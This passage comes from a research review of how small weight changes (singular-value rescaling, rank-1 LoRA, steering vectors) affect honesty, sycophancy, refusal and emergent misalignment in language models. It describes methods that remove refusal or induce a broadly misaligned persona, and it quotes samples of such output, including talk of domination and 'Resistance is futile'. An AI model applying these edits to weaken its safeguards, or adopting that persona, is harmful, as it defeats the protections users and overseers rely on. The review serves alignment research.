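If singular-value-only training turned up a "math dial", one would expect the multipliers to have some meaning in other models. Sun and colleagues tested this by moving multipliers from Llama-3-8B to Mistral-7B. They matched channels by order of strength, so the multiplier for the seventh-strongest channel in a Llama matrix went to the seventh-strongest channel in the matching Mistral matrix. Channels matched this way may have nothing else in common.

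| Mistral's score | Unchanged | Llama's multipliers | The same, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 13.02% | 11.96% | 10.52% |
| HumanEval (coding) | 43.29% | 45.12% | 40.24% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 71.76% | 72.01% | 70.82% |

Two of the three scores rose. The larger gain was on HumanEval, where it amounts to three of 164 problems. On the three tasks the multipliers were trained on, only one score rose, by 0.13 points. I'd expect roughly this pattern if the transfer did very little.

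Shuffling the multipliers lowered the score in all six cases, which the team takes as a sign that their order carries information across models. Another possible explanation is that training tends to leave the strongest channels nearly unchanged, so shuffling moves large changes onto them and does more damage, whatever the multipliers encode. Shuffling only among channels of similar strength would distinguish the two explanations.

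A second result also suggests that the name of the training set is a poor guide to what a vector of multipliers changes. For unfamiliar tasks, Sun's team mixes the vectors it trained on math, coding and science questions, and searches for the best weight for each. For competition math, the vector trained on grade-school math got the lowest weight of the three in both the Llama and the Mistral model. The team suspects, plausibly, that the harder problems depend more on logical reasoning.

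There is somewhat better evidence that the multipliers identify channels that matter within one model. In *PALoRA*, Bilgin, Barry and colleagues (2026) trained SVF on a reasoning skill and found the 64 channels in each MLP matrix whose multipliers had moved furthest from 1. These channels were scattered across the ranking by strength. The team then taught the model new facts with LoRA while penalizing changes along those channels' output directions. On average the model kept 95% of the SVF version's reasoning performance, more than with methods that protect the strongest channels. So a skill can depend on channels that a search limited to the largest singular values, such as TinyLoRA's, would miss. The paper also offers a proof that skills spread beyond the strongest channels, but the real evidence is the experiments, because the proof assumes that a skill's inputs barely overlap with those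 channels.

### Rescaling an adapter instead of the model

One can also apply the SVD to a trained LoRA adapter. Its singular vectors describe directions that proved useful in training, and a rank-16 adapter has only 16 singular values per matrix. *Spectral Surgery* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adjusts these values without further training. It uses 128 examples to calculate how sensitive the loss is to each singular value, then raises some and lowers others according to a fixed rule. Editing two matrices per layer gives 1,024 adjustable values for Llama-3.1-8B and 1,152 for Qwen3-8B.

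Across eight combinations of model and task, the best of four editing rules beat the unedited adapter seven times. The largest gain was from 74.0% to 78.4% on a test of commonsense questions. But one of the rules picks channels at random, and it still improved the score in five of the eight cases, usually by less than a point. Picking the best of several small random changes tends to produce a gain, so most of these improvements are weak evidence that particular channels matter.

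On IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions such as a length limit, the rule that follows the loss most closely cut Qwen3-8B's score from 59.0% to 17.3%. Without a constraint on the total size of the strengths, the score fell to 1.7%. Following instructions is closer to an alignment behavior than arithmetic is, and changing about a thousand numbers was enough to ruin it. However, each task had its own adapter, so we can't tell from this experiment whether such an edit would leave the same model's other abilities intact. Tian's team leaves safety to future work.

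Korotyshova and colleagues come closest to using singular values for alignment training in the usual sense. They first train a LoRA adapter by imitation, then apply the SVD to each of its two thin matrices, freeze the singular vectors and train only the singular values, roughly 2,000 to 4,000 in total. Their method, ESSA, trains these values without gradients. It generates many random variations of them, scores each resulting model, and moves the search toward the variations that scored best.

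This isn't quite singular-value-only fine-tuning, even of the adapter. The adapter adds the product AB, and with A = U_AΣ_AV_Aᵀ and B = U_BΣ_BV_Bᵀ the product is

AB = U_A(Σ_A V_Aᵀ U_B Σ_B)V_Bᵀ

The matrix V_AᵀU_B in the middle of AB mixes the channels of A with those of B, so changing the singular values in Σ_A or Σ_B can rotate the singular vectors of both the adapter AB and W + AB. ESSA can therefore make some changes that SVF can't, but only within the input and output directions that the adapter already covers.

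ESSA raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on IFEval to 55.5%, from 45.1% after imitation training. Reinforcement learning reached 48.3% when it trained the whole adapter and 69.2% when it trained all 8 billion weights. Korotyshova's team also trained Mistral-7B on a collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, with a separate model supplying the reward. GPT-4o compared ESSA's answers with those from ordinary LoRA reinforcement learning. It preferred each method's answers in 12% of comparisons and called the remaining 76% ties.

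The two trained models reached parity on a safety-related dataset, but this is weak evidence about refusal. The judge compared them with each other and not with their common starting point, so a high rate of ties could also mean that neither had changed much. The single preference score also mixes refusing harmful requests with being helpful, polite and clear.

This study's controls are more relevant to the question of dimension than its headline results are. Replacing the adapter's singular vectors with a random orthogonal basis lowered the GSM8K score only from 83.8% to 82.3%. Plain random search over the strengths raised the score from 72.3% after imitation to 84.2%, beating gradient-based reinforcement learning on the full adapter (82.3%). Good settings therefore look abundant near the starting point, at least for grade-school math. On harder problems, gradient-based training of the same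 kind of strengths reached at most 51.0%, compared with 72.3% for evolutionary search. The usual training method failed to find better settings that existed, which is another reason not to conclude much from failed runs.

### A lever for honesty

*AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) comes closest to testing one of this report's behaviors. Clark tries to build an adapter that makes a model more honest at a setting of α = 1 and less honest at α = −1, or the reverse. Honesty and sycophancy are separate behaviors, but a model that flatters a user at the expense of accuracy is both sycophantic and dishonest.

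The adapter trains rotations as well as singular values:

W'(α) = U(S + αΔS)R(α)Vᵀ + W_rest

S holds the strengths of 128 selected channels, ΔS holds the trained changes to them, and W_rest is the part of the matrix that stays frozen. R(α) is a trained rotation of the 128 channels' input directions within the space they span. After the rotation, a channel can respond to a mixture of inputs that previously drove several separate channels, so the adapter can make connections that rescaling alone cannot.

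The paper doesn't give the total number of trained parameters, but it can be estimated from the settings. A general rotation in 128 dimensions takes 128 × 127 / 2 = 8,128 parameters, and the strengths add 128, for 8,256 per matrix. With the stated maximum of 64 matrices, the total is about 528,000 parameters, more than 98% of which describe rotations.

Clark's method trains the adapter on 800 pairs of synthetic prompts that differ in one word, such as "You are honest" and "You are dishonest" before an unrelated sentence. It compares the model's internal activations on the two prompts, without having the model complete them, and trains the adapter so that α = 1 and α = −1 shift the difference in opposite directions. Further terms in the loss keep the output coherent. The only labeled answers are in a small validation set, which is used to identify which setting is the honest one after training.

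The test is quite different from the training data. It consists of 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas with yes-or-no answers, where honesty conflicts with loyalty, self-interest and other values. Clark's score, Steering F1, runs from 0 to 100. It counts answers that flip in the intended direction, subtracts those that flip the wrong way, and includes a penalty for changed answers to control questions on topics such as favorite colors and arithmetic.

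On Gemma-3-1B, the adapter scored 31.2, compared with 4.5 for telling the model to be honest or dishonest and 13.0 for more carefully engineered prompts. About 30% of the honesty-related answers flipped, and 2% flipped the wrong way. But the adapter's effect was not specific to honesty. It also changed 47% of the answers to control questions, such as those about favorite color, compared with 13% under simple prompting.

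Results also depended heavily on luck and on the model:

- Scores typically varied between random seeds with a standard deviation of 5 to 7 points.
- With the same settings, Gemma-3-4B scored only 5.5. Most starting points failed on models above 4 billion parameters.
- After a search for better settings, the best run on Gemma-3-12B scored 43.9, but it changed 68% of the control answers.
- Llama-3.1-8B reached 9.4 at best, less than half of the 19.9 that simple prompting achieved.

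A sample transcript in the paper doesn't support its argument. The model recommends telling a white lie at all three settings of α. Its preference for "yes" falls from 1.125 at α = −1 to 0.625 at 0, then rises to 1.000 at 1, although Clark describes the change as smooth and monotonic.

For singular-value-only training, the key result is an ablation, in which Clark removed one part of the method at a time:

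| Version, on Gemma-3-1B | Steering F1 |
|---|---|
| Strengths and rotations | 21.4 |
| Rotations only | 10.7 |
| Strengths only | 0.2 |
| LoRA | 1.0 |

Without the rotations, only the singular values can change, and the effect nearly disappears. The full method scores 21.4 here and 31.2 in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. Clark's list of failed ideas also includes training only the singular values, which Clark says gave some improvement but couldn't turn the channels toward the task.

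If this held up, it would mean that changing only the strengths of a small model's existing channels can't usefully control its honesty. I doubt the experiment is strong enough to show that. The strengths-only version had two runs, in a setup where results vary a lot between runs, and Clark had developed the loss and settings to work with rotations. The strongest reason for doubt is that LoRA failed as well, even though it can produce any low-rank change to the weights, including the rank-1 changes that make models broadly misaligned in other studies. Because LoRA is so flexible, its score of 1.0 is most likely due to the training setup. The ablation shows that rotations matter a great deal to this method, but it doesn't rule out that some set of singular values could make the model more honest.

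### One number that removes German

A researcher at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, got a much cleaner result by rescaling a different kind of channel. The goal was to remove a tiny model's ability to predict German text. The model has 67 million parameters, and training a single number raised its error on German to the level of random guessing while barely affecting its English. This took about 4 tokens (words or pieces of words) of German training text, plus as much English text as was needed to preserve the model's English. Rank-1 and rank-4 LoRA adapters on all the model's layers, with roughly 55,000 and 221,000 trained numbers, needed 32 German tokens.

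The number is the strength of one component in one attention matrix. The component has rank 1, like a singular channel, but it comes from a different decomposition of the matrix. An SVD is computed from the matrix alone, and its directions are perpendicular. Goodfire's method learns the components by running the model on text, with the aim that as many as possible can be switched off on any given input without changing the output. These components needn't be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix has singular values.

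The 2×2 matrix from the start shows why this matters. We can also split it by rows:

```
|  2   1 |     | 2  1 |     |  0   0 |
| -1  -2 |  =  | 0  0 |  +  | -1  -2 |
```

Both pieces have rank 1. Doubling the first gives a matrix with rows (4, 2) and (−1, −2). Changing the singular values cannot produce this matrix, because rescaling the singular channels always gives rows of the form (p, q) and (−q, −p). "Training one number per component" can therefore mean different things, depending on how the matrix is split into components.

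By mistake, the experiment protected only English. The LoRA adapters damaged French, Spanish and Italian along with German, and so did rescaling 16 components, most of which responded to foreign languages in general. Rescaling the single component left French and Spanish almost untouched but damaged Italian, apparently because the component is less specific to German than its automatically generated label suggested. A rank-1 LoRA confined to the same matrix still damaged all three languages, so choosing the right matrix wasn't enough to prevent the side effects.

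The best solutions reversed the component's sign instead of just shrinking it. Training can therefore use the sign reversal that the algebra allows, though the channel here wasn't a singular channel.

The figure of 4 tokens understates how much data the method used, and the author calls the comparison cheating, in a sense. The decomposition had already processed plenty of German text, and the labels came from looking at what activated each component. As with the line between an original and a fine-tuned model, most of the work of finding the direction happened before training began. The result is still informative because the component predicted, though imperfectly, what the edit would leave unchanged. It is an open question whether refusal or a persona has a component this specific in a model large enough to have a recognizable persona.

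### The missing experiment

Two methods that rescale activations do address the behaviors directly. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) finds the main directions of variation in the differences between a model's activations on sycophantic and honest answers, then multiplies the activations along those directions by a factor. On three datasets, factors below 1 made three models more sycophantic, and factors above 1 made them less so. *ASGuard* (2025) rescales activations to block a particular jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusal. Scaling alone can hurt unrelated tasks and increase over-refusal, so it then fine-tunes the model on suitable refusals with the scaling in place and removes the scaling afterward.

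Multiplying the part of an input that lies along a singular vector vᵢ by β has exactly the same effect on a matrix's output as multiplying σᵢ by β. But the directions in the sycophancy method come from activations and need not match any singular vector of the next matrix. If each direction is spread over many singular vectors, no small change to the singular values would have the same effect. These results therefore make it more plausible that rescaling could control sycophancy or refusal, but the experiments didn't test whether the model's own singular directions are the right ones to rescale.

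A direct test would not be expensive. Take one chat model and train only its singular values to remove refusal, to add sycophancy, to exploit a known loophole in a coding task, and to adopt the persona that fine-tuning on insecure code produces. For each behavior, the study would need:

- a random basis with the same number of trained strengths, to find out whether the singular vectors are special;
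- LoRA at a similar parameter count, with its own search over learning rates;
- both imitation and reinforcement learning, since singular values did so differently under the two on math;
- several seeds, and a gradient-free search wherever gradient training fails;
- judges that check whether answers are coherent and useful, plus tests of unrelated behavior.

If rescaling worked with both the singular vectors and the random basis, that would suggest that suitable settings are common. If it worked only with the singular vectors, that would be the first good evidence that earlier training had built channels that line up with the behavior. If LoRA worked but every attempt at rescaling failed, the behavior would probably need connections that the original channels don't provide.

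## Rank sweeps: how adapter size changes a misaligned persona

A single rank-1 LoRA adapter in one layer is enough to make a language model broadly misaligned. Larger adapters produce less misalignment in some experiments and more in others, depending on the model and the training data. Rank is therefore a poor measure of how complicated a misaligned persona is, but the sweeps give some evidence about how fine-tuning brings one out.

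### One adapter in one layer

Many of these experiments use three data sets: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. For *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues had GPT-4o write harmless questions on each topic, along with subtly wrong answers. Every model they fine-tuned on such data, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, became misaligned on unrelated questions while staying coherent. Most of the misalignment rates in this section come from standard open-ended questions, often the same eight. An answer counts as misaligned if a judge model scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above about 50 for coherence.

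A full-sized setup for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct puts a rank-32 adapter on every weight matrix in every layer, 336 in all. After training on the medical data, 18.8% of the model's answers were misaligned. In 2025, researchers reduced the setup to nine rank-1 adapters, which still produced misaligned answers 11.25% of the time, and then to one. Each small adapter is attached to a matrix whose output is added to the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

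At rank 1, the two thin matrices in LoRA shrink to a column a and a row b:

W' = W + ab

For an input x, the product bx is a single number, so the adapter always adds the same vector a, scaled by that number. The row b works like a condition, and a is the change the adapter makes when the condition holds.

A rank-1 adapter still has thousands of trained numbers. In this model the vector *a* alone has 5,120 entries, all set freely by training, so the result shows only that a suitable direction exists.

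The basic finding has held up. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) report in *An Emergent Mirage* that both a single rank-1 adapter and a full set of rank-32 adapters made the model misaligned when trained on the financial advice. Two related claims held up less well. The first is that the adapter's direction turns sharply when the model becomes misaligned. When Rao's team alternated between harmful and safe training data, the direction turned sharply in the first phase but not in the later ones, and they concluded that such turns don't reliably track behavior. The second is that a few dozen safe examples are enough to realign the model. The team's safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. Once they matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and further harmful training could misalign the model again.

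### A shared direction that the adapter barely uses

To see what the misaligned models have in common, Soligo's team averaged a model's activations over misaligned answers and over aligned ones, then subtracted the second average from the first to get a persona direction for each layer. Adding the direction to the original chat model's activations, a technique called steering, caused up to 50% of its answers to be misaligned. The team also tried ablation, which removes the part of the activations along the direction. In the nine-adapter model, ablating each layer's own direction cut misalignment from 11.25% to zero, and ablating a single direction at every layer cut it to 1%.

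The direction also carries over between data sets. A direction from the nine-adapter medical model reduced misalignment from 20.2% to 4.5% in a 336-adapter model trained on extreme-sports advice. Soligo and colleagues report that directions from different fine-tuned models have a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

Surprisingly, the single rank-1 adapter mostly hadn't learned this direction. At the same layer, the cosine between the adapter's output vector a and the shared direction is only 0.04, so 99.8% of the vector's squared length lies outside that direction. The small overlap is probably not pure chance, since two random directions in 5,120 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√5120 ≈ 0.014 in size.

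An adapter's vector can be nearly perpendicular to the shared direction and still cause misalignment if it is long and has a small component along that direction. Suppose that behavior depends only on how far the activations move along the shared direction. A vector with a cosine of 0.04 to that direction then has the same effect as the shared direction itself if it is 25 times as long. The two vectors may also differ where they enter the model but produce similar changes after later layers, since those layers are nonlinear.

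There is some evidence for both explanations. Removing the shared direction from the adapter's vector lowered misalignment by 30%, while removing it from all the activations at that layer lowered it by 76%. So the component that the adapter writes along the shared direction accounts for only part of the adapter's effect. In later layers, the changes that the two vectors produce reach a cosine similarity of 0.42, far higher than random vectors would give. Whichever explanation matters more, the direction a small adapter learns is only one of many that would have worked, so we can't treat it as the place where the persona is stored.

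### A predicted peak

The first large rank sweep was run to test a guess about why training on insecure code makes models broadly misaligned. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, Cundy (2025) proposed that a small adapter has too little room to build new features for writing insecure code, so it can only amplify features the model already has, including a malicious persona that would write such code. Cundy, of the AI safety organization FAR.AI, compares this to method acting.

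If the guess is right, misalignment should peak at an intermediate adapter rank. An adapter of very low rank can hardly learn anything, so it should leave the model aligned. One of very high rank should behave like full fine-tuning and learn the coding habit without the persona.

Cundy trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three random seeds each. The loss on unseen insecure code fell steadily as rank increased. Misalignment started low, peaked at a rank of around 50 and then declined, as predicted.

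The support is weaker than it sounds because misalignment was only around 2%, and most of the effect came from two questions, one asking for the model's wish and one about making a quick buck. Other questions showed different patterns or almost no misalignment. The largest adapters still caused statistically significant misalignment, which shouldn't happen if limited adapter capacity is the only cause.

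Two technical problems also affect the results at high ranks, where the decline occurs. Above rank 192, Cundy had to store the model's weights at 4-bit precision to fit them into memory, so precision changed along with rank. Models that had learned the task better also tended to answer ordinary questions with code, which the judge often marks as incoherent. The test discards incoherent answers, so it may have excluded more of the answers from the larger adapters.

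### Less misalignment at higher rank, in one model

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, ran a shorter sweep on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B, again with insecure code. They also ran full fine-tuning, which Cundy couldn't do for lack of memory. Their main measure divides misaligned answers by all answers, including incoherent ones, which makes it stricter than usual.

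| Method | Misaligned, of all answers | Misaligned, of coherent prose | Insecure code | Cosine with persona direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% | 0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% | – |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% | 0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | about 0.3% | – | – | −0.10 |

The last column compares the persona direction with the average shift in activations that training caused. A positive number means training moved the model toward the persona.

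Misalignment falls at every step, even among coherent prose answers, so models switching to code doesn't fully explain the decline. The exact size of each step is uncertain because each rank had only one training run, with 800 answers. Rank-32 LoRA, for example, scored 5.1% in this sweep but averaged 3.4% in the paper's main comparison, which used several seeds. The contrast with full fine-tuning is better supported. It held across four seeds, and misalignment under full fine-tuning stayed at or below 1.6% of coherent prose answers across a range of learning rates and training lengths. Testing several learning rates at each LoRA rank would help isolate the effect of rank, since changing the rank also changes how far a given learning rate moves the weights.

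Drake and Eberstadt's results agree with Cundy's only at high rank, where both experiments found less misalignment. At the lowest ranks, Drake and Eberstadt found the most misalignment, while Cundy found little. The experiments used different models and prompt formats, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

The pattern may also be specific to this model. In the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5, misalignment stayed at about 2% or less at every rank. Google's Gemma-2-27B learned to write more insecure code (about 21% against 10%) but gave misaligned answers only 1.7% of the time, compared with 0.5% for its control.

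Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice still made about 22% of the 32B model's answers misaligned, and about 24% of the 7B model's. Risky financial advice gave 13.9% at 32B, and extreme-sports advice gave 6.4%. A separate rating of how blatantly harmful the training answers look put the sports advice highest and the medical advice lowest, so the amount of misalignment doesn't simply follow how harmful the answers appear.

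A larger adapter can even increase misalignment. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters at ranks 4, 16 and 128, on data that included insecure code and bad medical advice. Average misalignment rose from 7% to 23% to 29%. Each combination was run only once, but misalignment rose with each increase in rank in three of the four models and leveled off in the fourth. In separate runs with full fine-tuning, every model trained on risky financial advice or subtle misinformation reached between 17% and 37%.

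These adapters changed only two kinds of attention matrix and were trained on 1,000 examples, so at rank 4 they may have learned too little. That would match the left half of Cundy's curve. Extra rank seems to have two opposing effects. It helps an adapter learn from its training data, but it may also let the adapter learn a narrow skill without the persona. Which effect is larger would then depend on the data, the model and the amount of training.

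### Does a small adapter borrow a persona?

Drake and Eberstadt explain their results by how much a method can change the model and how far the training task is from broad misalignment. Insecure code looks like ordinary code and doesn't state any harmful intent. Learning to write it from scratch takes a lot of capacity, so a small adapter reuses the persona as an approximation that takes less, while full fine-tuning learns the coding habit directly. Bad medical advice is much closer to the persona, so learning to give it makes the model broadly misaligned even when training can change every weight.

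Soligo and colleagues found independent evidence that broad misalignment is easy to learn. It reduces the training loss more than narrow misalignment does for the same size of weight change, and random disturbances harm it less. To get a model that gave bad advice on only one topic, they had to penalize changes in its behavior on other topics. Adding good advice on those topics to the training data didn't work.

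The account needs a persona that exists before fine-tuning and can drive behavior. Drake and Eberstadt tested whether a persona can drive behavior by taking the persona direction from one fine-tuned model and adding it to the activations of another, which shared only its pre-training with the first. Across three seeds, 2.83% of the answers became misaligned, against about 1.1% with random directions of the same length. The misaligned answers came from all eight test questions. They excluded a fourth seed because it had produced only one misaligned answer in 251, too few to calculate a direction. The effect looks real but small, though 2.83% is not far below the 3.4% that rank-32 training itself produced.

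The paper is inconsistent about which models can show the persona. According to one passage, steering a base model (one without chat training) mostly damages its coherence. But in the largest transplant test, the base model that received the transplant gave 71 misaligned answers out of 2,000, compared with 18 for a random direction.

Ablation had a larger effect. In the 32B model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own persona direction from a band of late layers cut misalignment from about 21% to about 10%, while removing a random direction left it near 22%. Removing the persona direction from every layer cut the rate to 3.1% but also reduced coherence. This shows that the direction matters for the medical model, but it is weaker evidence about small adapters, because this model was fully fine-tuned on different data. Removing the persona direction derived from insecure code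 didn't reduce the medical model's misalignment, so the persona that small adapters supposedly draw on isn't interchangeable with the medical model's persona.

The training loss gives more direct evidence about borrowing. Before fine-tuning, shifting the 32B model's activations toward the persona lowers the loss on insecure code with a slope of −0.52, while a random direction has a slope near zero. After full fine-tuning, the persona slope is also almost zero, as one would expect if the model had learned the task without the persona. But before fine-tuning, the slope on secure code is −0.37, about 70% as steep as on insecure code, so much of what the direction contributes must be useful for writing code in general.

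Some of the other evidence also fits the account loosely:

- The share of answers with insecure code is 1.4% at both rank 1 and rank 32, while misalignment falls by half. If larger adapters become safer by learning the narrow skill, that skill should have increased.
- Full fine-tuning moves the model away from the persona direction even when the training data are secure code. The negative cosine is thus a general effect of the method here, not a sign that the model found an alternative to the persona.
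- When Drake and Eberstadt penalized the size of the weight change in full fine-tuning, misalignment stayed near 1% or below. They conclude that the structure of the change matters more than its size. But the penalty also wiped out most of the insecure coding, which left little learning for a persona to assist.
- Other researchers have reported that full fine-tuning on insecure code does misalign GPT-4o. The account can accommodate this if insecure code lies closer to the persona in GPT-4o, but nobody has measured that distance. Even within Qwen2.5, the geometric measure of distance that Drake and Eberstadt tried separates the data sets only weakly.

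The evidence is better against one alternative, that full fine-tuning first produces the persona and then suppresses it as training continues. In that case, misalignment should rise and then fall during training, but it did not exceed 0.75% at any of the eight checkpoints, including one after only 11 steps, when most answers were still prose.

### Steering away makes it worse

Drake and Eberstadt trained the 7B model on bad medical advice while pushing its activations away from the persona direction. Misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50%, with an increase in all three seeds, which suggests that the direction is not a simple control for misalignment. Pushing along random directions left misalignment between 15% and 20%, slightly below the level without steering.

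They attribute this to compensation. If fitting the harmful training answers requires a component of 3 along the persona direction, and the researchers subtract 4 throughout training, the weights have to learn to produce 7, and all 7 remain when the subtraction stops. Chen, Arditi and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier used the same principle in reverse. During training, they added a bad trait's direction, which they call a persona vector, so that the weights had to shift less toward the trait to fit the data.

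Random directions didn't have this effect, which supports the idea that the medical model uses the persona. But when Drake and Eberstadt steered the 7B model toward the persona while it trained on insecure code, it became no more misaligned than when they steered it in a random direction. This shows that the persona isn't just a coordinate that training can set. A direction that changes a model's answers while it runs may not help install the behavior in its weights.

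Projecting out the direction during training sets its component to zero whatever the weights produce, so the weights can't compensate along that direction as they can when a fixed amount is subtracted. With rank-32 LoRA and insecure code, Drake and Eberstadt found that projection lowered misalignment to 2.0% of coherent prose answers, compared with 5.1% when a random direction was projected out. The model kept most of its tendency to write insecure code.

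In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) got a stronger result on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by removing several directions together. Misalignment after training on bad advice fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. However, the model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it had been trained on, so the intervention may have blocked its ability to act as a bad adviser at all instead of separating the broad persona from the narrow task.

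### One layer, one example

Another experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code, restricting training to one layer at a time. Adapters at layers 21 and 41 caused strong misalignment, one at layer 31 caused a moderate amount, and one at layer 51 caused almost none. Rank 32 generally had a larger effect than rank 4, unlike in Drake and Eberstadt's sweep. All the adapters also made the model less coherent.

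The researchers then averaged the change that each adapter made to the activations and used the average as a steering vector on the original model. The steered model gave similar answers, including contempt for women and totalitarian plans for the world. But matching the adapter's level of misalignment required multiplying the vector by 20 to 150, depending on the layer, and reduced coherence more than the adapter did. A single fixed vector seems to capture part of what an adapter in one layer learns.

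One training example can be enough to find such a vector. *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* trained a steering vector for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct with the model's weights frozen. The vector was trained to make the model continue a piece of web server code with one particular malicious snippet, such as a command to delete every file. With the vector applied, the model responded to open-ended questions by talking about domination, surveillance and suppressing dissent. It sometimes wrote "Resistance is futile" when asked for three thoughts on humans and AI.

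The vectors often triggered refusals, so the author added another vector to suppress refusal. The refusal-suppressing vector alone caused much less misalignment. Anecdotally, the method also failed with less blatantly malicious code. At moderate strength, the vector for a remote-access backdoor produced general malice, but at high strength the answers shifted to hacking and code. Evidently, a single direction can contain both a general and a specific component, and the steering strength determines which one appears.

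Four vectors trained on four different malicious snippets had pairwise cosines between 0.217 and 0.374. A fifth vector, trained to make the model answer a harmless question with "Killing all humans", had cosines of about 0.1 with the other four. These values are all well above chance, but far below the values near 1 that would be expected if there were only one misalignment direction to find.

### What "low-dimensional" means for a persona

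A misaligned persona is low-dimensional in the sense that a small adapter can trigger it and it is partly shared between data sets, but it doesn't lie along one axis. The main challenge to this reading is that Soligo and colleagues found a cosine similarity above 0.8 between the misalignment directions of different fine-tuned models, which suggests that a single direction accounts for nearly all of the behavior.

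High cosines can be misleading, because a model's activations vary far more along some directions than along others. The directions (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99, almost entirely because of the first coordinate. If activations normally have a spread of 100 along that coordinate and 1 along the others, a shift of 10 there is unremarkable. Whitening corrects for this by dividing each coordinate by its usual spread. The directions become (0.1, 1, 0) and (0.1, 0, 1), and their cosine drops to 0.01.

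Drake and Eberstadt applied this correction to the persona directions from their four data sets. The cosine between the directions for financial and sports advice fell from 0.57 to 0.04. The largest corrected cosine was 0.27, between insecure code and medical advice, and the others ranged from 0.03 to 0.12. Measurement noise can't explain such low values, since separate training runs on insecure code gave directions with cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 between them.

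The correction doesn't invalidate the earlier transfer results. Removing the medical direction sharply reduced misalignment in the sports model, so the two must share something that affects behavior. Drake and Eberstadt's own transfer test, from code to medical advice, failed even though those two directions had the largest corrected overlap. The experiments used different model sizes and training methods, and no single measure of similarity yet predicts which directions will transfer.

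A small subspace describes the persona better than a single line does. Nadaf looked for one by running the original model, before any harmful training, on the same answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious. The differences in activations gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four topics. On a scale where 1 means identical subspaces, the average overlap between topics was 0.513, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. Adding the shared part to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

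But removing the shared part from an already misaligned model reduced the misalignment by only about 36%. Either the rest depends on other directions or this kind of removal is too weak. In both cases, the dimensions that are enough to trigger the persona don't account for everything that sustains it after training.

Summary statistics can make the persona look simpler than it is. Nghiem and colleagues tracked how fine-tuning shifts a model along seven trait directions, including honesty, power-seeking and sycophancy, and found that one axis explains 78.6% of the variation between runs. But in two of their four models, harmless training on math problems moved the model along almost the same axis as bad medical advice did, though not as far. Distance along the axis isn't a reliable measure of misalignment either. Two Llama models moved equally far, but one gave misaligned answers 4% of the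 time and the other 29.2%.

The team also analyzed the full activations without reducing them to seven traits, and five directions explained at least 96.9% of the variation in each model. But with only 12 runs per model, from four data sets, a few directions would explain most of the variation even if the underlying behavior were complicated. The term *low-dimensional* can also be used loosely. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) applies it to a case in which the ten strongest components hold only 60–70% of the information about misalignment.

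Comparing models' behavior can test whether a persona has only one dimension, without depending on any choice of directions. If it does, two models with the same overall misalignment rate should misbehave in the same ways. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on 13 data sets each and measured changes in eight behaviors, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. They then compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the usual eight questions. In the typical pair, the behavior that differed most was 0.28 apart on a scale where 1 is the largest possible increase, about four times the difference expected from sampling noise. Some of that gap may come from differences that existed before fine-tuning, because the two models in a pair could come from different original models.

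The misbehavior also spreads unevenly. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained models on 12 combinations of three topics and four tasks, such as giving advice or summarizing a text. Misalignment carried over more strongly to other topics within the same task than to other tasks. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that the original model's activations predicted much of the spread. The further a prompt's activations were from those of the training prompts, the less malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73.

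In the nine-adapter model, two of the rank-1 adapters respond mainly to medical misalignment and six to misalignment in general, although the classifiers behind this finding were at best 69% accurate. Steering with different subsets of the adapters supported the same division. So even one of the smallest known versions of the persona has at least two parts, one tied to the training topic and one that carries over to other subjects.

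## Small weight changes that weaken or restore refusal

A rank-1 change to a chat model's weight matrices can make the model refuse nearly every harmful request in a standard test, with little effect on its other abilities. Similar changes can weaken refusal, or restore it after fine-tuning has weakened it. All of these changes alter more than the singular values, so this evidence comes only from methods related to singular-value-only fine-tuning.

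Much of the work builds on a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues, which reported that a single direction in the activations mediates refusal in the chat models they tested. Removing this refusal direction made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Removal does little damage to most benchmark scores, but it lowers scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reported losses of 3.0 to 8.3 points on that test across seven models.

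### Writing a push into the weights

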